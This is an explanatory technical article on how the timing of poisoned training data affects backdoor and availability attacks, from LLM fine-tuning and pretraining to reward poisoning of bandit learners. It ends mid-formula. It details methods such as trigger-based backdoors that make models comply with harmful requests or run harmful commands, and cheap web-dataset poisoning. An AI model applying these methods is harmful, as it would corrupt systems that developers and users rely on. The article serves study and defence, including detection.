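# When Poisoned Training Data Does the Most Damage, and How Defenders Can Detect It

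## What is a training-time attack, and what does its timing mean?

A training-time attack, also called poisoning, corrupts what a machine learning system learns from so that the finished system misbehaves. The attacker may insert false examples into a dataset, change the labels on real ones, or falsify the rewards a system learns from. Attacks on finished systems tamper with their inputs instead. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The damage depends on both how much the attacker corrupts and when the corruption happens.

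Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how the timing of poisoned samples affects Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in poisoned samples that taught it to comply whenever a certain phrase followed the request. They placed these samples all at the start of training, all at the end, or shuffled throughout. Twenty poisoned samples planted the behaviour when they came at the start, but not when they came at the end. With 100 or more, poison at the end worked very well, while the behaviour planted by early poison gradually weakened over the long stretch of clean samples that followed. Shuffled poison worked best overall. When the team repeated the runs with updates that shrank as training went on, poison at the end mostly failed.

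### How a system learns

Most modern systems learn by gradient descent. A model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters, and a loss $L$ measures how wrong its output is on a training sample $(x, y)$. At each step $t$ the training program takes a batch $B_t$ of $b$ samples, computes which change of the parameters would lower the loss on them, and makes a small change in that direction:

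$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the change. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Souly and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 32, so a run on 10,000 samples took about 313 steps. Twenty poisoned samples and the twenty ordinary refusals that went with them filled little more than one step. A poisoned sample enters the formula just as a clean one does, but its effect depends on $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$, which can both change over the run.

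In supervised learning, every training sample comes with the answer the model should give. A classifier learns from these samples to sort inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send model updates to a central server, which combines them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of being given the correct answers. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. This step is called a transition, and it consists of the state, action, reward and next state. In the video game Pong, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the rewards are points. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time.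 To find out which actions earn the most reward, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. An offline agent learns from records or a model of the environment that it receives beforehand. An online agent produces its own training data as it acts, so a corrupted reward can change which data it sees next.

### What the attacker is after

An attacker may just want the system to work badly. NIST calls this an availability attack. One of its examples is a spam filter that learned to block legitimate mail after being trained on spam padded with words from legitimate messages. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent attack makes the agent earn little reward.

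Other attackers have a particular behaviour in mind. For a classifier this could be a wrong label on a few chosen inputs. For an agent it is a whole target policy, written $\pi_\dagger$. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out what this takes when the attacker can alter the rewards or the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Let $\rho(\pi, \widehat{M})$ be the average reward that a policy earns in the altered environment $\widehat{M}$. The attacker needs

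$$\rho(\pi_\dagger, \widehat{M}) \ge \rho(\pi, \widehat{M}) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi,$$

so that the target policy wins by a margin $\epsilon$ and a competent learner will settle on it. They proved that changes to the rewards can always bring this about, if the attacker can afford them. Changes to the transition probabilities sometimes cannot.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. MPI-SWS's tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) fits backdoors into the same scheme by treating them as target policies that match the best policy in every state the agent normally meets and depart from it only in trigger states. General damage also fits the scheme, with the attacker accepting any policy whose value falls below some threshold. NIST notes that availability attacks, which cause this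 general damage, usually show up in standard performance figures. A backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice it at any point in the run.

### Three clocks

"Early" and "late" can refer to three different clocks.

The step clock, used in the Llama experiment, counts updates within a single training run. Within a run, the order of the training data can do harm by itself. According to *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), moving 75 selected samples to the front of the training order lowered a network's test accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points early in training. In federated learning, the natural unit is the round, in which participants send their updates and the server combines them.

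The stage clock measures time by the phases of a longer pipeline. A language model usually starts with pretraining, where it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers then train it on prompts paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they train it on human preferences between responses, either directly, through direct preference optimization (DPO), or by building a reward model and using it for reinforcement learning. Many add further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Smaller systems also have stages. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) lists the training stage among the things an attacker controls, and distinguishes between poison present from the start and poison added when the owner updates a trained model.

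Poisoned data can enter in one stage of training and do its damage in a later one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus and kept all later data clean. The backdoor made the finished agent run a harmful command. It hardly showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works, so someone who tested the model only then would have thought the attack had nearly failed. After clean SFT, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, misbehaved on 92.0% of prompts containing the more effective of two triggers, and on 92.7% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

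The calendar clock records when people created or collected the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that depend on it. The first, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads later. An address may change hands and its content may change before the download, so the user trains on something the dataset's makers never saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M. Older lists were easier to poison because they contained more lapsed addresses. The second attack, frontrunning, exploits scheduled snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Moderators there revert vandalism within minutes on average, but a bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in the copy permanently. Carlini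 and colleagues recommended countering split-view poisoning with cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether content has changed since its collection. For frontrunning, they proposed taking snapshots in random order, or holding edits back long enough for moderators to catch the bad ones.

An attack's training stage, training step and calendar date can vary independently. Hu and colleagues assumed that their documents entered the corpus at random positions, which makes the attack early by stage but neither early nor late by step. Similarly, a page that someone altered years ago can land in any batch of a run that starts tomorrow. The calendar date mainly affects whether an attacker can get data into the corpus at all, and whether a defender who keeps dated records can trace it later.

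### Moments within an episode

In reinforcement learning, "attack timing" often means when an attacker strikes during an episode, which is one run through a task, such as a single game of Pong. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) distorted the images seen by agents that had finished training. In Pong, a distorted image does no harm when the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close. The attacker therefore struck only when the agent strongly preferred one action over the others. Across five Atari games, this reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

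Nothing in that experiment changed the agent's policy, and *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about attacks of this kind. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether corruption early in training is worse than corruption late in training. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), on agents that learn by copying demonstrations, separately studies how to poison the demonstrations and when during an episode a trigger does the most harm. The two kinds of timing can also overlap, since an attacker may pick out vulnerable time steps while the agent is still learning.

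Sarkar and colleagues use timing in another sense. Their attacker cannot change rewards but can delay each one for a limited number of steps, so that the agent connects it with the wrong action. This training-time attack corrupts learning through the delay itself, and an attacker could carry it out early or late in a run.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison between early and late poisoning should give the attacker the same budget at both times, and the unit of that budget matters. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. The same percentage can therefore represent very different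 amounts of poison. A budget of 0.1% is 100 million tokens in the pretraining corpus of Hu and colleagues, but only about 25 examples in the 24,500-example SFT set used by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

The same difficulty affects one of Sanderson and colleagues' results. They report that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed amount of poison between SFT and DPO than by putting it all in either one. In one test, they compared 0.5% poison in SFT plus 1% in DPO with 1.5% in DPO alone. But the SFT figure is a share of the 4,500 refusal examples and the DPO figure is a share of the preference pairs, so the same total percentage can mean different numbers of poisoned samples. The result is good evidence that poison in the two stages works together, but weaker evidence about how best to divide a fixed number of samples.

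Experiments on timing also need to control for the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Many training runs lower the rate towards the end, so late poison can look weak mainly because the rate is low, rather than because of what the model has already learned. Using a constant rate isolates the effect of the poison's position. A realistic schedule is still worth testing because it is closer to what an attacker would face.

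Clean data is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing early and late poisoning, because in a run of fixed length, early poison always has more clean training after it and less before it. Souly and colleagues isolated the effect of the training beforehand using Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They took one model's checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 pretraining batches and trained each on the same ten poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, so more prior training did not make the model harder to poison with this backdoor. The experiment does not show how much of the earliest backdoor would have lasted to the end of pretraining, since the team continued clean training only from the latest checkpoint.

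### Which damage?

For backdoors the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\left[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ adds the trigger to a test input $x$ and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of unwanted behaviours. Researchers count successes differently. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and count a success if it misbehaves even once, on the reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times. Their percentages are higher than a single try would give, and one should not set them beside single-try figures from elsewhere. For an agent with a target policy, Rakhsha and colleagues use the share of time steps on which its action differs from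 the one the attacker wants, so there a low number means a successful attack.

Clean performance is how well the system does on ordinary inputs. It is the main measure of harm for an availability attack, while for a backdoor it shows how well the attack is hidden. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. A backdoor that also activates on these inputs is easier for a tester to find by accident.

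Persistence is how much of an attack's effect remains after further training on clean data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) defines it loosely, counting a pretraining attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with unpoisoned models. An attack can succeed at first and still not persist. Sanderson and colleagues reached over 90% ASR by poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in SFT, but clean preference training afterwards reduced the ASR of backdoors planted in SFT to almost zero.

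General damage can also fade. In *Let the Neurons Die*, a network trained with one set of added samples started near 85% accuracy, well below its clean baseline, but had roughly caught up by the end of the third epoch. In another case, 200 added samples still lowered accuracy by 10 points after five epochs. Measuring accuracy only after the first epoch would not have distinguished the temporary damage from the lasting damage.

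The most damaging time to poison training data therefore depends on how damage is measured. In the Llama experiment, with a constant learning rate and at least 100 poisoned samples, poisoning late in training led to a far higher attack success rate (ASR) at the end of the run than poisoning early. When the learning rate decreased during training, that advantage disappeared, and spreading the poisoned samples randomly through training led to the highest ASR.

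Early attacks are harder to detect. In the Pythia experiment, near-trigger accuracy dropped after the poisoning, then recovered quickly under clean training, while the ASR declined only slowly. If the poisoning happens early, that warning sign has time to fade before anyone tests the finished model. In small image classifiers, Hong and colleagues found that poisoned samples produced larger gradients than clean ones. The gap was wider when the model had already trained on clean data, because by then the clean samples produced only small gradients. A developer who monitors gradients would therefore have a better chance of noticing a late attack, even when that attack has the higher ASR.

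## Why does the same poisoned sample matter more at one step than at another?

A poisoned sample directly changes the model's parameters only at the step where the model trains on it. Later steps start from the changed parameters and may shrink, preserve or enlarge the change. The damage to the finished model therefore depends on the learning rate and the sample's gradient at that step, and on how later training affects the change.

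### Following one poisoned gradient through a run

Suppose two training runs start from the same parameters and see the same batches in the same order, except that at step $t$ one of them also receives a poisoned sample. Let $g$ be what this sample adds to the batch's average gradient. (If the attacker altered a clean sample instead of adding a new one, $g$ is the difference between the two samples' gradients, divided by the batch size.) Right after that step, the parameters of the two runs differ by

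$$\delta_{t+1} = -\eta_t\, g.$$

Both runs then take the same clean steps, but from slightly different places, so their gradients differ slightly too. The Hessian $H_k$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch $k$, describes the curvature of the loss. Moving the parameters by a small amount $\delta_k$ changes the gradient by about $H_k\delta_k$, so one clean step turns the gap into

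$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \delta_k - \eta_k H_k \delta_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,\delta_k.$$

Applying this at every step until the end of training, step $T$, gives

$$\delta_T \approx -\eta_t\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,g.$$

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues use this formula to estimate how the finished model would differ if one sample had been left out of one step. They credit the formula to Hara and colleagues (2019).

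The damage depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on ordinary inputs or on inputs with a trigger, the shift changes it by about $\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top \delta_T$. Even a large shift does no harm if $m$ does not change in that direction.

### A worked example with one parameter

With a single parameter and constant curvature $h$, each matrix becomes a number. If the learning rate is also constant, the final shift has size

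$$\eta\,|g|\,(1-\eta h)^{T-t-1},$$

as long as $\eta h$ is between 0 and 1. The poison fades geometrically, and the speed depends on $\eta h$. At a learning rate of 0.1, this share of the original shift remains:

| Curvature $h$ | After 100 clean steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

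At a curvature of 1, half of the shift is gone after seven steps. At 0.001, losing half takes almost 7,000 steps. Later poison has more effect in both cases, but at 0.001 the difference is so small that a short run would hardly reveal it. If the curvature is negative, as it can be in parts of a neural network's loss, the shift grows instead. At a curvature of $-0.1$, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

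When the clean loss has high curvature along a parameter, training on clean data strongly pulls that parameter back after something moves it. This suggests why the effects of some attacks fade and others last. Poison that lowers performance on ordinary inputs is counteracted by clean samples with the right answers for similar inputs. Clean data hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so the clean loss can be almost flat in the direction that matters to the attacker. This fits the Pythia experiment, where near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly under clean training while the backdoor itself faded slowly.

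Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by rewriting the formula. In their version, a sample's influence is the effect of its own gradient minus a correction for each later sample, and the correction grows with the overlap between the two samples' gradients. In their example, an early text about quantum computing keeps its influence if it remains one of the few on the subject, but it hardly matters if the model later trains on many similar texts, because the model would have learned the same things without it.

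### What a falling learning rate changes

Besides weakening late poison, a falling learning rate protects early poison, because the clean steps that would have removed it become smaller.

Take a learning rate that falls as $\eta_t = c/t$. Each later step multiplies the shift by $1 - ch/k$, and for large $k$ the product of these factors from step $t$ to step $T$ is about $(t/T)^{ch}$. Multiplying by the initial step size $c/t$ gives

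$$|\delta_T| \approx \frac{c\,|g|}{T^{ch}}\; t^{\,ch-1}.$$

Only the last factor depends on when the poison arrived. Early poison does more damage if $ch$ is below 1, and late poison does more if $ch$ is above 1. With $ch = 0.5$, a sample at step 100 has ten times the influence of the same sample at step 10,000, while with $ch = 2$ it has a hundredth of the influence.

When $ch$ is exactly 1, the timing of a poisoned sample doesn't matter. The simplest case is a running average, where $c$ and $h$ are both 1 and the parameter is the mean of all values seen so far. One false value among a thousand moves the mean by the same amount wherever it appears.

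Language models more often use a rate that falls in a straight line to zero. Here the influence of a sample is approximately proportional to

$$\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)\exp\!\left[-\tfrac{a}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^2\right], \qquad a = \eta_0 h T,$$

where $\eta_0$ is the starting rate. When $a$ is greater than 1, this peaks at $t/T = 1 - 1/\sqrt{a}$, which is neither the beginning nor the end. For a run of 10,000 steps that starts at a rate of 0.1, the most damaging moment comes 97% of the way through if the curvature is 1, 68% of the way through if it is 0.01, and right at the start if it is 0.001.

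A real network has a different curvature in each of a vast number of directions. Under the same schedule, poison can therefore do more damage late in training if clean data counteracts the attack, and early if clean data has no effect on it. A run as a whole may have no single most dangerous step.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the poison moves the parameters only slightly, so that the curvature is the same for both runs from then on. This assumption is far from true for deep networks near the start of training.

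Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical image classifiers with the same batches and the same random choices, but nudged the parameters of one copy at a chosen moment. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two finished networks. A rise in the middle means the networks have settled in separate valleys of the loss. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, changing a single weight at the start was enough to separate the copies in this way. The same nudges had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and past the halfway point only very large ones had any. Some of the nudges imitated one extra batch of training data, so they are a reasonable stand-in for poison. The gap between the copies did not grow at the exponential rate that linearised dynamics would produce,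 so the formula does not even describe how the copies diverge here.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. In one network, the perturbation led to a different solution if it came before about iteration 2,500 and made little difference after that. In another, the cutoff was somewhere between iterations 100 and 500.

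This sensitivity is of limited use to an attacker. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks until they performed about equally well, so ending up in a different valley did not make a network perform worse. A few poisoned samples at the very start could easily change which network training produces, but the attacker has no obvious way to predict or steer the result. The sensitivity also means that nobody can reliably calculate the effect of a sample seen in the first moments of training by following its gradient forward.

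The formula is better supported for steps later in training. Wang and colleagues tested their estimates on a small classifier of handwritten digits by removing samples from the last epoch and retraining, and the estimates correlated strongly with the real changes. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the error stays bounded however long the run is, if the learning rate is low enough and falls fast enough. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable, so the formula should work better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. However, some language models became less stable under fine-tuning the longer they had been pretrained.

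The best position for poison can also depend on how much there is. In the Llama experiment, early poison worked best with twenty samples, and late poison worked best with a hundred or more. The first-order effect can't explain this switch, because to first order, five times as many poisoned samples produce five times the shift wherever they are placed. Something else must have caused it, perhaps because each poisoned sample changed how the model learned from the next.

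### How well models retain data from different steps

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention directly. They ran finished language models again on every batch of their training data, in the original order, and recorded the loss. A lower loss on a batch means the model retained it better. They did this for about 600 training configurations, with models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

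In one test, the learning rate was cut to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the model best retained data from just before the cut. To test whether this affected performance, ten models with 610 million parameters were each given the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of the run. The model that received the text when retention was highest became the best at code, ahead of the one that received it last. When the learning rate instead fell in a straight line to zero, the model best retained data from slightly before the end of training, as in the calculation above.

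These models used AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models. It rescales each gradient by its recent typical size, and at every step it also shrinks all parameters slightly, which is called weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues show that the update from step $t$ enters the final parameters with the weight

$$c_t = \eta_t \lambda \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_k \lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. This is the same product as in the one-parameter example, with weight decay in place of curvature. Unlike curvature, weight decay acts equally in every direction, including those about which clean data has nothing to teach. It is slow, though. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical strength, and at a learning rate of 0.001 the parameters then average over roughly the last 10,000 updates. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps is much too short for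 weight decay to wear a backdoor away.

The weights $c_t$ alone overestimated how much the models retained from early training. By the end of training, the loss surface had shifted so much that an early update no longer helped with the batch that had produced it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights by a power of $t/T$, which shrinks them for early steps. They could then closely predict the shape of the retention curve, even for models larger than those used for fitting.

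Their account also explains why ending the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 on school-level maths problems improved the model with 8 billion parameters on a test of such problems, but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculated that this last phase covered only about three steps for the larger model, at a learning rate close to zero. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case in a small model. Extra curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate was still high at the start of that phase, but not when the schedule had already lowered it. The developers suspect that the rate was then too low for the model to adapt.

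This evidence is about useful data, but the optimiser processes poison the same way. However, the retention curves come from batches that resemble the rest of the training data. Later batches do less to counteract poison with a rare trigger, so its effect could outlast that of ordinary text from the same step.

### Influence over a whole run

Wang and colleagues applied their formula to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. They estimated how much each batch influenced the finished model's loss on held-out text. Influence was very high in a short opening phase, while the loss was dropping quickly. It was low through a long stretch in the early and middle parts of training, then rose steadily for the rest of the run.

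The one-parameter example predicts the late climb, since later batches have fewer clean steps after them. The opening peak comes from gradients that are very large at the start and shrink soon afterwards, so later batches never fully undo the big changes the first ones make. Batches in the middle matter less because their gradients are ordinary and plenty of similar text follows them.

In a separate test, the team chose training batches whose gradients matched those of held-out text, which improves the model but takes a lot of computation. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the opening phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit.

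The three parts do not directly show when poison is most dangerous. First, Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate to make the comparison fair. A sample's real effect includes the learning rate, which is usually low during warm-up and at the end of training, so both peaks would be lower in practice. Second, the scores measure influence on general performance, and a backdoor's influence could follow quite a different curve. Third, the estimates treat the optimiser as plain gradient descent, although models like this one train with Adam.

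### The worst moment depends on what the model is learning

An average over all data hides differences between samples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied these differences in a two-layer network small enough to understand completely. The network learned the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It separates animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

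They removed the dog from the training data for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs, and measured the effect on the other items. Removing the dog hurt performance on the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped most around epoch 6,000. At first the dog helped the network learn what mammals have in common, but later it interfered with telling the two animals apart. For the sparrow, the critical moment came earlier, because the network separates birds from mammals before it separates dogs from cats.

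The same sample can therefore help at one step and harm at another. Both the sample's gradient and the curvature in the formula change as the model learns, and the product can change sign. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a particular skill would do best to poison the data the model sees while learning it, and a defender who knows roughly when that happens could check the data from that period more closely.

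Lee and colleagues measured the loss during the 100 epochs of the removal, not at the end of training. Their experiment therefore shows when a sample matters most to what the network is learning at the time, but the network may have caught up completely afterwards.

They found a similar effect in a language model with 14 million parameters. Language models learn fairly suddenly to continue a repeated sequence: after seeing "A B" and then another "A", they expect "B". Giving such repetitions extra weight sped up this learning considerably more when the ability was just beginning to form than it did earlier.

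### Can a model recover from a bad start?

In the one-parameter example, enough clean training removes any damage as long as the curvature is positive and the learning rate does not fall too fast. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) argued that deep networks do not always recover this way. They took the idea from biology, where a kitten that cannot see properly through one eye early in life may never gain normal sight in it, even if the eye itself recovers.

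In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on blurred versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, then switched to sharp ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

In that test, switching later also meant training longer on blurred images, so it doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the attack budget's size. In a second test, the team fixed the budget at 40 epochs of blurred images and varied when the blurring began. The harm was greatest when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase of rapid learning, and blur introduced much later had little or no effect. A constant learning rate and constant curvature would produce the opposite pattern. The team attributes the result to the network building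 its basic visual features early and then losing the ability to reorganise them.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the effect in networks simple enough to analyse. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices, with no nonlinear step between them. Theirs had two parallel pathways, like two eyes. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned everything, and the blocked pathway never took over its share. Blocking it late changed almost nothing. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned. The whole network still gave the right answers in every case, so the experiment shows that early events can determine how a network does its job, but not that they can do lasting damage to its performance.

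A second experiment did find such damage. The network had to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers after first being trained on a different, more complicated table. Long training on the first table made it worse at filling in the second. The effect was stronger in deeper networks and absent in networks with a single layer. The learning rate was constant, so a falling rate can't explain the damage. But the damage was permanent only when clean data was scarce. It appeared when the network was given 2,000 of the second table's 10,000 entries, and vanished when it was given 3,000 or 4,000.

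A falling learning rate explains much of the effect in the original image experiments. Achille and colleagues lowered the rate by 3% every epoch. After 60 epochs of blur, it was at 16% of its starting value, so the clean epochs that followed could change the network much less than in the comparison run. To address this objection, the team also trained at a fixed rate and still found critical periods. But that rate was only a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so the control removed the decline but kept the rate low.

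In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the damage and nearly closed the gap by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to sharp images. The higher the new rate, the better the network recovered. When the early problem was a very small training set instead of blurred images, the reset closed the gap completely. Most of the damage that Achille and colleagues described as impossible to overcome therefore persisted because the learning rate was low. Pawlak tested only one type of network on one dataset, and a small gap remained after blurring, so early experience may still have some lasting effect. Reinforcement learning has a related problem, the primacy bias, in which an agent relies too heavily on its first experiences.

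### How much is a blurred image like poison?

Achille and colleagues blurred every image for dozens of epochs, whereas most poisoning attacks, including those on language models in the previous section, corrupt only a small fraction of the data. Their experiments also measured accuracy on ordinary images, so the results are relevant to availability attacks but don't test backdoors.

Blur also does a different kind of harm. It removes fine detail, so the network learns not to look for it, while poison more often teaches a false connection between an input and an answer. Achille and colleagues tested something closer to poison by shuffling which label belonged to which class, and the network recovered fully once the labels were corrected. It also recovered from training on upside-down images. Replacing the images with pure noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. A network seems to relearn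 labels easily, but has more trouble recovering when it never learned to detect the right visual features. The shuffled labels were still consistent, with every image in a class receiving the same wrong label, so this evidence doesn't cover an attacker who might mislabel images at random, or only a few of them.

An early attack on input quality is therefore more likely to do lasting damage than an early attack on labels, at least in image classifiers. The images would not need to look badly degraded. In Pawlak's experiments, moderately strong JPEG compression, which is common when photographs are saved as small files, left accuracy more than two percentage points lower when the learning rate was not reset. Changes in brightness or colour saturation did no lasting harm.

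In the closest match to a targeted attack, Pawlak degraded only the images of certain classes. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the network often mistook images from other classes for members of the degraded ones. Returning to a higher learning rate helped less than it had when every image was degraded. A defender trying to remove early poison with a high learning rate and clean data should expect the same difficulty with a backdoor, since larger steps speed up forgetting only where the clean data counteracts what the model learned from the poison.

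## Why is timing different when the agent gathers its own data?

The formula in the previous section compares two training runs that use the same clean data after the poison arrives. In reinforcement learning, the poison can also change the data that follows. A corrupted reward can change the policy, the changed policy gathers different data, and training on that data changes the policy again.

This feedback loop adds a term to the formula. On fixed data, one clean step multiplies a small shift $\delta_k$ in the parameters by $I - \eta_k H_k$. When the agent gathers its own data, the shift also affects which samples arrive, and this changes the average gradient by a further amount, $D_k\delta_k$. On average, the shift then becomes

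$$\delta_{k+1} \approx \left(I - \eta_k (H_k + D_k)\right)\delta_k.$$

If $D_k$ opposes the curvature $H_k$, clean training removes the shift more slowly, or even enlarges it. Like the original formula, this one assumes that changes are small. But even a small shift can change which action the agent takes, and from then on it may see entirely different data.

### A bandit with two arms

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0.5. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far, which is A if no one interferes.

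If an attacker falsifies A's first reward as 0, A's average is 0 and B's is 0.5, so the learner picks B in every later round and gets half the reward it would have gotten from A. Because it never tries A again, A's average stays at 0 however long training lasts.

If the attacker instead waits and lowers A's hundredth reward by 1, A's average drops to 0.99 and the learner carries on as before. To push the average below 0.5 with that single change, the attacker would have to lower the reward by more than 50. An attacker who can only lower rewards to 0 would have to falsify a hundred in a row.

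The direction of the change also matters. If the attacker raises B's first reward by 1, to 1.5, the learner picks B again, but the next two genuine rewards lower B's average to 1 and then 0.83, and the learner returns to A. A falsely low reward is harder to correct because the learner avoids that option and so doesn't collect the genuine rewards that would raise its average.

Random exploration lets the learner recover. If it picks an arm at random in 10% of rounds, a rule known as ε-greedy, it still tries A about once every 20 rounds after the attack on A's first reward. The first genuine reward lifts A's average to 0.5, level with B, and the second lifts it to 0.67. If ties go to B, the learner takes about 40 rounds on average to return to A and loses about 19 units of reward in the meantime.

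### The exploration schedule

To keep this learner on B, the attacker has to falsify A's reward repeatedly as the learner explores. A's average must stay below 0.5, so the attacker has to lower the reward by about 0.5 per visit on average. If the learner always explores 10% of the time, it visits A about 50 times in 1,000 rounds and 50,000 times in a million, so the reductions total about 25 and 25,000. Many learners explore less over time. If the chance of a random choice in round $t$ is $1/t$, the learner visits A about four times in the first 1,000 rounds and seven times in the first million, so the reductions total only about 2 and 4.

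*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this for noisy rewards. The attacker sees each reward before the learner does and can change it, but does not know the arms' true averages. The attack succeeds if the learner picks the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The upper bound on the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is roughly proportional to the total amount of exploration, $\sum_t \epsilon_t$. This sum grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if exploration falls as $1/t$, and linearly if exploration is constant. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with falling exploration, the attacked learner picked the worse of two arms 9,994 times, up from 6 without the attack.

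The attack requires little tampering because the attacker alters rewards only when the learner picks an arm other than the target. Raising the target arm's rewards instead would mean altering them every time the learner picked it, which is nearly every round.

Another common learner, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", explores without any randomness. It picks the arm with the highest score

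$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

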